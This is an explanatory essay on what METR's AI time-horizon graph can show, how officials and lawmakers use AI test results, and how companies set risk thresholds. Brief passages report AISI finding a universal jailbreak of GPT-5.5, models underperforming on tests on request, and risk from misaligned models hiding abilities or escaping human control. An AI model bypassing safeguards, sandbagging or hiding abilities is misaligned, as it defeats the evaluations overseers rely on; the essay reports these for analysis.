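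In some fields, task length hardly predicts whether a model succeeds. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and the models' success. Kwa still didn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes a person poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of office and other paid work. In such fields, a time horizon has little meaning even if someone can calculate one.

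A time horizon of a given length doesn't mean that a manager can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. The people METR timed knew little about the code beforehand, like a new hire or a freelancer. In one comparison on problems from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. A task that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take an experienced employee roughly 17 minutes to an hour.

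Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI takes over. Even if a model needs help half as often, its failures on longer tasks may be more complicated and take longer to fix. To work out how much faster a team becomes, Kwa would need records of how long its members spend writing prompts, waiting and checking output.

Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret. People usually do projects that long with colleagues and a manager's feedback, but METR's tasks involve no other people. Kwa asked whether an AI model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback or entirely alone, and answered that METR's tasks cannot show which.

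Kwa still stood by the long-run trend of the time horizon doubling every six to seven months, and by the projection that it would reach a month of work (167 working hours) in 2030. He considered these more important than any single model's horizon.

### The ceiling of spring 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and none took more than 30 hours. As models began to succeed at most of the long tasks, the set became nearly saturated. If a model completes nearly every task up to 30 hours, its true horizon could be 50 hours or 500, and the estimate will depend heavily on a few failures and the shape of the fitted curve.

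A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon by hours, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. METR keeps most of its tasks secret, and when the analyst dropped the public ones, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR suspected that the model was just good at that kind of problem. Whatever the reason, readers couldn't tell from the graph that so few problems accounted for almost five of the 12 hours.

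METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May it added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This was the last addition to the old series, so an official who consulted the graph over the next six months would have seen no new points, even though companies kept releasing stronger models.

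### The November update

METR published a new version of the graph on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two main changes. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgement.

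The length of tasks that AI can finish continued to grow on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would reach Kwa's 167 hours in seven or eight months, around the middle of 2027. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would get there by early 2028. So the long-run trend Kwa defended in January already looks too slow.

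The results on judgement were much weaker. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that the models did poorly on them.

How bad the first result is depends on how many human-written test designs the same staff would have found useful. But both results fit a common explanation of where AI has improved fastest. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best when a program can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of its measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's original tasks all have checkable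 answers too. Kwa pointed out that companies can train models on any task a program can mark, so it is very hard to write such a task that doesn't overestimate how well a model would do in real work.

The graph's steep line comes from tasks in the area where training works best. It is good evidence of progress in that area, which includes much of the work of building AI, but weak evidence of progress in choosing which research to do.

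### The levels move more than the slope

Outsiders have criticized the human times more than any other part of the graph. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR recruited a small number of people, mainly through its own staff's contacts, and paid them by the hour, so most of them earned more by working slowly. METR did offer bonuses for speed and success, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Witkin concluded that nobody could draw meaningful conclusions from the graph.

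ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put much of this to the test in November by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Together with METR's own checks from March, the results show how far different choices move a model's 50% horizon:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
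| Use only the secret tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Correct for random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume an error in all the times as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

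Witkin objected that METR never calculated confidence intervals for the human times, and thought the intervals would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in those times, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by only 14%. Witkin also worried that models had memorized public solutions. Dropping the public tasks had only a small effect, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the horizons.

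The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is because if every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, so the whole line moves down but its slope stays the same. An error of 2.3 times is about 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that shifts the date when the trend reaches any given length by only about five months.

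This defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour, but its 16-hour tasks take only eight. If the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 in 16 months, METR will report four doublings, or one every four months. The true horizon will have doubled only three times, or about every five months.

Witkin thinks this kind of error is likely because a specialist might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. METR often had to estimate times for the longest tasks instead of measuring them, and Kwa relayed a colleague's concern that this could distort the apparent speed of progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error in the opposite direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for an average engineer, and true growth would be faster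 than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

Changing the set of tasks also tests the slope. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the original trend from 2019 to 2025 with a trend that used new estimates, based on a larger set of tasks, for models from 2023 onwards. Both had a doubling time of 196 days. They agreed partly because they shared their earliest points, but the result is still some evidence that the original choice of tasks did not create the trend.

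Nguyen and Fithian looked at whether equal steps on the graph mean equal gains in ability. They analyzed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. They found that among tasks of about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. A jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold and look the same on the graph.

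Their curve predicted AI models' results on unseen tasks better than the standard curve on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models of GPT-4's era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the estimates for the strongest models barely changed. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time, the points almost matched METR's graph after rescaling. METR's figures may therefore measure relative ability on these tasks better than they measure the time a person would need.

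Lewis (2026) takes this concern further in *General capability*, arguing that no scale exists on which each unit always means the same improvement in AI ability. If that is right, "the length of software tasks doubles every four months" can be true, while "AI is becoming twice as capable every four months" has no clear meaning.

The slope also describes only the past. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable growth models fit METR's data about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Forecasts based on the trend therefore depend on a choice of model that the data do not settle.

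### Horizons on companies' own work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the graph is misleading about real work even if METR calculated it correctly. In Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the evidence is data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the research tasks that their own employees give it. Naam compares the companies' 80% horizons with those that the METR trend implies:

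| Estimate Naam compares | Multiple of OpenAI's figure | Multiple of Google's figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| METR-style estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR-style estimate for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the last row's estimate of 26.7 hours by the two ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. According to Naam, OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend would predict. The slow growth is a more serious challenge than the short horizons, because the slope is the part of the graph that has held up best when reanalyzed.

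Naam blames the graph's limits on the need for tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out most of the mess of real jobs. He doesn't accuse METR of carelessness, and he credits forecasters with some very accurate predictions. METR's researchers found a similar pattern in their original paper. They rated tasks for messiness, and no model they tested succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, though those models are now long out of date. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges a gap in its own data between checkable work and judgement.

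The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest because they compare estimates for the same models. The ratios of 133 and 177 compare the companies' figures with the best model available anywhere, so part of the difference may be that some models are better than others.

Naam took all the METR-style estimates from conversions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, so none of them are METR's own measurements. One reply Naam records is that ECI might not be the ideal measure, and the 26.7-hour figure gives some reason to agree. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon, the slope in the invented example would put its 80% horizon at only about eight hours, which would be 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times.

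Another reply is that some requests may be impossible. METR's tasks all have solutions, but an employee might ask a model to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a hopeless idea work. Suppose 15% of requests were impossible. To succeed 80% of the time overall, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6, a true 80% horizon of one hour would then appear to be 12 minutes. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. Impossible requests could therefore shrink Naam's ratios considerably, but at 15%, a 33-fold gap would still be nearly sevenfold.

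Whose hours are counted could matter more. METR counts the hours of people new to the code, who in its own comparison were 5 to 18 times slower than the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI and Google count the hours of their own experienced researchers, that difference alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but not why the companies' horizons grew more slowly.

The remaining reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. Naam's comparison includes little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparably detailed data, and it removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Anthropic could test this reply by publishing the same figures as OpenAI.

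Naam's evidence shows that a 20-hour horizon does not mean 20 hours of an employee's ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that AI progress is slow, because four months is a short period and employees may give a better model harder tasks, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved.

### What a decision maker may infer

A minister or executive who sees the graph can reasonably draw these conclusions:

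- AI models have improved very quickly at self-contained software tasks with checkable answers, and a rule or contract that depends on what they can't do in this area will soon be out of date.
- A model with a horizon ten times longer than another's is better at these tasks, as long as both horizons are within the range that METR's tasks can measure.
- If METR's horizons are all too high by a factor of two or three, AI will reach a given length some months later than the trend suggests, but not many years later.

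The graph does not justify these conclusions:

- An AI model with an eight-hour horizon can do an employee's job for a day.
- One model is better than another because its horizon is 20% longer.
- A horizon in software applies to law, medicine, management or physical work.
- A company will need half as many programmers each time the horizon doubles.
- AI progress has stopped because METR has not added a point for several months.
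- A model is safe because its horizon is short, or dangerous because it is long.

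## How officials and legislators use AI test results

Knowing what METR's graph can show matters only if officials and legislators draw conclusions from figures like it. Politicians rarely explain which evidence persuaded them, so most information about this comes from interviews, surveys and a few decisions that journalists followed closely. These sources suggest that AI scores affect official decisions less directly than the debate over misleading scores implies.

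### What practitioners do with a score

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how benchmarks affected their decisions. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The three in policy were two research scientists and a senior manager, so the interviews show how some advisers treat scores, but not how ministers or legislators do.

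Everyone used scores to compare models, for example to check whether a new version had got worse. A better score was often enough for academic researchers, one of whom remarked that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy wanted more than a better score before they acted. One policy researcher explained that a government needs to know a model's absolute capabilities, while benchmarks mostly show relative ones. Koyejo made the same distinction about rankings.

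A low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it approved. One engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark, and a scientist who built safety tests got nervous when colleagues proposed doing so.

It can be rational for officials to give more weight to a failed benchmark than to a passed one. Suppose half of all candidate models are fit for a job, and that 90% of the fit models pass a benchmark but so do 60% of the unfit ones. A model that fails then has only a 20% chance of being fit, down from 50%, while a model that passes has a 60% chance, only slightly higher than before. An easy test like this is more useful for ruling models out than for choosing among those that pass.

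Hardy and colleagues also tagged passages in the transcripts by theme. They marked 10 as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a decision influenced by one, and 2 as describing a result that made no difference. These are counts of passages, not people, but they suggest that scores mattered to decisions even among people who said they distrusted them.

The interviewees may have exaggerated their caution, because looking beyond a score sounds more professional than simply following it. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and reached few people who had rejected benchmarks altogether.

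One policy researcher who studied future AI abilities highly valued "vibes-based" evaluation, meaning trying a model out by hand, because it remains useful when new kinds of model appear. Manheim used the same word for what policymakers fall back on when they give up on testing. Both may be right, since someone who has tried dozens of models will notice much more in an hour than a minister would.

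### A survey of national security officials

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed people closer to power. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey and sent 350 invitations through professional networks. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for a 2025 statement against developing superintelligent AI without scientific consensus on its safety, supported the work.

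About 87% of the respondents had served in the US government, typically for ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of those with government experience, 17% (about 16 people, including staff) had worked in or for Congress. The survey therefore provides substantial evidence about security officials but very little about legislators.

Respondents' median guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median guess for AI far beyond human level was 2038, although twenty people thought that would never happen.

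Many respondents thought their colleagues were behind. In answers to an open question, they described a national security community that assumes it has years to prepare. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others blamed a shortage of technical staff, which they thought left the government dependent on companies whose claims it could not check. One described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Still others pointed to the lack of any independent capacity to test AI systems before the military uses them.

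If these respondents are right, the main problem is that officials accept vendors' claims before reading any figures, because they have nothing to compare the claims with. This fits the incentives explanation better than the McNamara fallacy. The respondents did not agree that colleagues err in only one direction. One thought that leaders overestimate AI's present abilities and underestimate how hard it is to build AI into military equipment, though both mistakes make AI look more useful than it is.

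The question asked for the biggest gap in the community's understanding, so critical answers were to be expected. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no percentages for these answers. They used a language model to help find the themes, then checked the result by reading the full responses. They warn that people who already considered AI an important policy issue may have been more likely to take part. They did not ask which benchmarks or graphs respondents had seen, so the survey can't show whether such figures shaped anyone's views.

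*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of a survey, misreported a median as a share of respondents. Respondents gave their own probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the median was 33%. The announcement gave the result as 33% of respondents expecting this to happen. If all 111 respondents had answered 33%, the median would have been the same, but none of them would have expected it. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so the share who thought it more likely than not was between a quarter and a half, and could happen to be 33%.

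The same announcement opened with the claim that "a majority of national security experts" put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, less than a third of those who took the survey. An official who read only the announcement would have formed two wrong impressions, even though the research was careful and no company had distorted it.

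There is less evidence about elected and local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt too poorly prepared and informed to make decisions about AI. Republicans moved towards majority support for regulation between the two surveys. ChatGPT, which anyone could try, may have influenced them, but so may other events that year. Both surveys predate the models now in use, and local officials have little say over the most advanced models. The Danish councillors who misread satisfaction figures were also elected, but the figures were not about AI.

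### Choosing tests that officials can act on

Some evaluators design their tests with busy officials in mind. Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, told an audience in Washington that before building a test, a team at RAND asks whether showing that an AI system has a certain ability would "activate policymaker attention and action". Policymakers have to care about the ability and be able to do something about it.

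Wei accepted that this can mean testing abilities that are not the most worrying in themselves. But evaluators can connect these abilities to something officials already worry about and to an existing policy, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, or to a promising new one.

The team then chooses a method. Wei described a ladder on which each step is more realistic and more expensive than the one below:

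1. Multiple-choice questions, such as those in GPQA.
2. Questions that the model answers in its own words.
3. Long tasks with many steps, which the model carries out largely by itself.
4. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do something with and without AI help.

Finally, evaluators have to present the result to someone who may have one minute to read a one-page summary. Wei criticized reports that "just spit out a number" and advised connecting each result to a specific account of how harm could occur, a risk threshold and the measures an official could take. Context also helps officials notice slow change. If each of ten successive models is only 5% better than the last, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth is 63% better than the model before the series began.

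This advice is sensible by Manheim's standard, since he thought a result that can't change a decision is worthless. But if evaluators prefer abilities that fit existing laws, they will test others less, and officials may take the lack of results as a lack of danger. In the national security survey, 39% of respondents ranked people gradually ceding control to AI among the three greatest threats. No treaty or export rule covers that, so a test of it would do poorly on Wei's criterion. American nuclear planning had a similar gap, because its method was built around blast and had no place for fire damage.

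When a briefing combines a measurement with a recommendation, the two are harder to tell apart. Wei's team reduces this risk by running many benchmarks on many models to give policymakers an overview, and RAND's testing centres take no money from industry. An official who receives one striking result from any evaluator should still ask what else the evaluator tested.

### David Sacks and the clustered scores

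The best-documented case of a senior official publicly reasoning from AI scores is a post by David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He published it on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints it in full.

Sacks argued against a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI system improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes superintelligent. He reasoned that one company would then be pulling away, but the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks", companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing in different things. He concluded that the "Doomer narratives" were wrong, and called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across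 most kinds of thinking). He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported this caveat. Fortune (2025) repeated the clustering argument for business readers as a reason not to fear AI's effect on the economy.

The scores were good evidence that no company had a decisive lead among released models in August 2025. They were much weaker evidence about what would happen next, because most people who expected a takeoff expected it later. Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario put it in 2027, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from their organization, the AI Futures Project, gave a range of two to ten years.

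Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance of a rapid takeoff within ten years. If takeoff is still some way off, similar scores across companies in 2025 are nearly as likely under that theory as under its rival, say 90% against 95%. Seeing them should lower the official's estimate only to about 29%. But if the theory implies that one company should already be far ahead, so that similar scores have only a 20% chance, seeing them should lower the estimate to about 8%. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against the second version of the theory but very weak against the first.

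The gap between companies also doesn't measure how fast they are all improving. If every company's time horizon doubles every seven months and the second-best company is always three months behind, the leader's horizon will always be about 35% longer than its rival's, whether those horizons are minutes or weeks long. The two companies would look even closer on a nearly saturated test.

Tyler Cowen agreed with Sacks. He wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that he was pleased with GPT-5 but saw it as evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive.

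Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI had caused disappointment by giving an important name to a modest improvement and then mishandling its release, but that GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's exponential trend. The newsletter worried that officials such as Sacks would have "a false sense of security". The same issue also covered new METR research which found that AI agents often wrote working code that needed cleanup before anyone could use it, so METR's own scores might overstate AI's practical value.

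*GPT-5*, a post by thezvi, describes people in Washington quickly deciding that GPT-5 was a failure and that AGI was no longer a concern. Dean Ball, who had just left his job advising the White House on AI and is quoted in the post, thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In thezvi's view, GPT-5 had not changed the administration's policy of selling American chips and models as widely as possible. That policy was already months old, and GPT-5 was only "the latest talking point".

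Models from rival companies have stayed close since then. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders. But by October, METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Scores can therefore stay close while AI speeds up its own development, a combination that Sacks's argument treated as unlikely.

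Sacks used a benchmark again in July 2026. By then he had given up his White House title and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers. The Beijing company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which took first place on a leaderboard where people compare AI-written web pages without knowing which model wrote them. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he called this "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with proposed rules, such as government approval for new models.

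Building the visible part of a website is a narrow skill, and first place on one leaderboard doesn't show that China has caught up overall. Sacks also cited results at or near the top of other benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat some strong American models in a broader ranking of text answers, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks opposed strict rules in both years despite opposite reactions to the scores, treating the rules as unnecessary in 2025 because close competition was reassuring, and as dangerous in 2026 because it was alarming.

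These positions are consistent, since in 2025 he was mostly describing competition among American companies, and a Chinese rival is a different matter for someone who wants America to win. But they make it doubtful that the scores decided his view. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted him saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

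### From a government test to a decision

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes AISI's test of GPT-5.5 around the time of the model's release in April 2026. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

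AISI then tested the safeguards meant to stop customers from using this ability. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's refusals on a wide range of requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not run the tests needed to confirm this. OpenAI still released the model to the public, but reserved the riskier uses for customers it had vetted.

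OpenAI had to respond to the specific failure that the test found, but the test did not determine the release decision. This resembles Hardy and colleagues' finding that bad results carry more weight than good ones. A single jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the account, objected that OpenAI was "grading its own homework" and had no duty to listen to AISI, though he did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

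Anthropic faced a similar decision about Mythos, which was slightly better at hacking, and chose to restrict access. The two companies therefore made opposite decisions with nearly the same test results. The capability score alone can't explain either decision. The companies may have trusted their safeguards to different degrees or weighed the commercial costs differently.

Mythos seems to have influenced Washington more than any published score has. The Trump administration had previously rejected government oversight of new models. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI, had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that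 the White House was considering a formal role in vetting every new model before release.

Officials spent weeks negotiating an order under which companies could submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg then led a last-minute push against the order, and Trump dropped it. On 2 June he signed a version with a window of up to 30 days. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly said it could not be read as allowing agencies to create a licensing requirement. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured both the shorter window and the voluntary terms when some people wanted mandatory testing.

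That account comes from one anonymous source, and the president had his own doubts about the earlier order. Still, the sequence suggests that evidence of AI's hacking ability helped put testing on the agenda, and that bargaining settled its terms. Nobody seems to have cited a measurement to explain why testers need 30 days instead of 90. A figure for how long a thorough evaluation takes would have been useful. AISI found a jailbreak in six hours, but checking that none remain takes far longer.

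### A number written into law

Legislators can make a figure decisive by writing it into a statute. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Lawmakers had no agreed test for this, so they added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a standard unit of computing work.

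By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If its developer doubles the data, training needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceeds the threshold.

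A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to make the case. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class because of its abilities, its number of users or other criteria.

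Computing power is useful as a legal trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because leaking test questions or asking a model to underperform does not change it. But it is a proxy for ability, with errors in both directions. As the best models improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that no longer match them. Better methods also allow capable models to fall below the threshold. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 could be matched in 2027 by one that took 5 × 10²⁴, half the legal threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold for this reason.

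In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. According to Lawfare, his own order of June 2026 tells agencies to design a voluntary process in which a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government may therefore never apply a threshold to a developer who doesn't ask, whereas the European approach risks applying a bad threshold mechanically.

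A legal threshold is the clearest example of reliance on a metric, because a different figure would have changed the outcome. It doesn't show that lawmakers misjudged AI. They may have known that computing power is only a rough measure of ability, and chosen it because companies could apply the rule in advance, which nobody could do with an accurate one.

### Misread, unseen or cited afterwards

Officials can misjudge AI in at least three ways even when plenty of test results are available, and each needs a different remedy. Some officials misread a result and would have decided differently if someone had explained it. Some never saw the result and would have decided differently if they had. Others had already decided and cited the result in support, so neither an explanation nor access would have changed their decision.

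When DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, commentators repeated that it had cost about $6 million. That figure covered one training run for an underlying model and left out the research and equipment behind it. According to thezvi, this misunderstanding helped persuade people that China had caught up, when r1 was well behind the best American models. Seven months later, many people made the opposite error and underestimated GPT-5. Its name led them to expect a leap, and they overlooked the improvements OpenAI had released under other names since GPT-4.

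Many officials had no test results to interpret. In April 2026 CISA, the agency that protects America's civilian networks, reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although the National Security Agency was using it. PPC Land (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed an agreement for access only around 1 June, about two months after the company announced the model. During those months, European regulators had to judge one of the most capable hacking systems in the world largely from what other people told them. Officials may also lack everyday experience with AI. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, noticed that many of the people asking him about GPT-5's supposed failure barely used AI, and that workplace rules kept some of them from trying particular models.

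Sacks is the strongest candidate for the third group, since he opposed strict rules before GPT-5, after it and again after Kimi K3. Consistency alone doesn't prove that he ignored the evidence. He believes that light regulation let America win the internet, and someone with that belief can reasonably interpret new scores as supporting it. Several of his critics held their views just as firmly, and they cited METR's graph as readily as he cited benchmarks. A fair test would be to ask each side in advance which result would change its mind. Sacks came close to naming such a result in 2025, when he reasoned that in a true takeoff the leading company would leave the others behind.

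Of the three groups, clearer reports help only the people who misread figures. Officials without figures need access to the models, and they need staff who can test them. Some respondents to the national security survey complained that the government lacked such staff. The third group is the hardest to persuade with evidence of any kind. A threshold that lawmakers set in advance has some effect even on this group, because its members must commit before they know which companies the threshold will cover.

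## From capability scores to judgements of risk

AI companies have set their own thresholds, usually for abilities instead of computing power. For example, a company may promise extra safeguards once a model can break into well-defended networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Like the EU's legal trigger, these thresholds are a proxy for how much harm a model is likely to cause, which is what governments want to know and can't determine from ability tests alone.

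### From ability to harm

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use an AI model to attack hospitals. The company's safeguards stop 95% of them. The model always gets into a network that nobody is watching, but hospital security teams defeat 80% of the remaining attacks. Then 1,000 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 = 10 attacks succeed each year.

Now suppose another company publishes the weights of a weaker model, so that anyone can download and run it. This model succeeds only half the time, but users can remove its safeguards. The number of successful attacks is then 1,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 100, so this model does ten times as much harm as the first one even though its score is half as high.

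Safeguards on the best models may also reduce risk for only a limited time. In 2025, AISI found that models with public weights were six to ten months behind the best models in hacking, and it has since measured smaller gaps. It cautioned that these gaps do not predict whether models with public weights will match more recent jumps in capability, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview.

A model can also do damage that nobody asked for, in which case its tendencies matter more than its users' intentions. METR divides the risk from AI agents inside companies into means, motive and opportunity. A capability score measures only the means. Opportunity grows as companies give their models more work. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

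Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, makes a similar distinction. It uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, is low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The others concern matters such as how much harm known misalignment would cause and whether the company would stop it in time, so even a perfect test of ability would not settle most of the argument.

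### How a company threshold works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of these policies follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company describes an ability that would pose a severe risk.
2. It tests new models for that ability. The testers try to draw out the best performance each model is capable of, which they call elicitation.
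3. It compares the results with the description and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. If the model has crossed it, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft.

Comparing test scores with a risk threshold takes judgement, because companies describe abilities in the real world but mostly test them in artificial settings. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. No benchmark can include many real critical systems, so someone has to decide whether the test resembled real conditions closely enough.

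Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that the model was at the Critical level, and it stepped up its testing of safeguards and security to match. Under this standard, a company needs proof that a model is safe, so an inconclusive test triggers safeguards that it would not trigger if the company were waiting for proof of danger. But proof of safety has to come from tests that find no dangerous capability, and such results are often weak evidence.

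### What a reassuring test leaves

Suppose a company's advisers think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Their test has a 60% chance of detecting the ability if it is there and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The test finds nothing.

Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability, and the test would miss 120 of them. It would correctly clear 665 of the other 700. So 785 models would pass, and 120 of those, about 15%, would be dangerous.

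If the test's detection rate falls to 20%, it misses 240 of the 300 dangerous models. Of the 905 models that pass, about 27% are dangerous. The advisers have learned almost nothing, but they report the same result to the minister.

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the chance that remains after a negative result is

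*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

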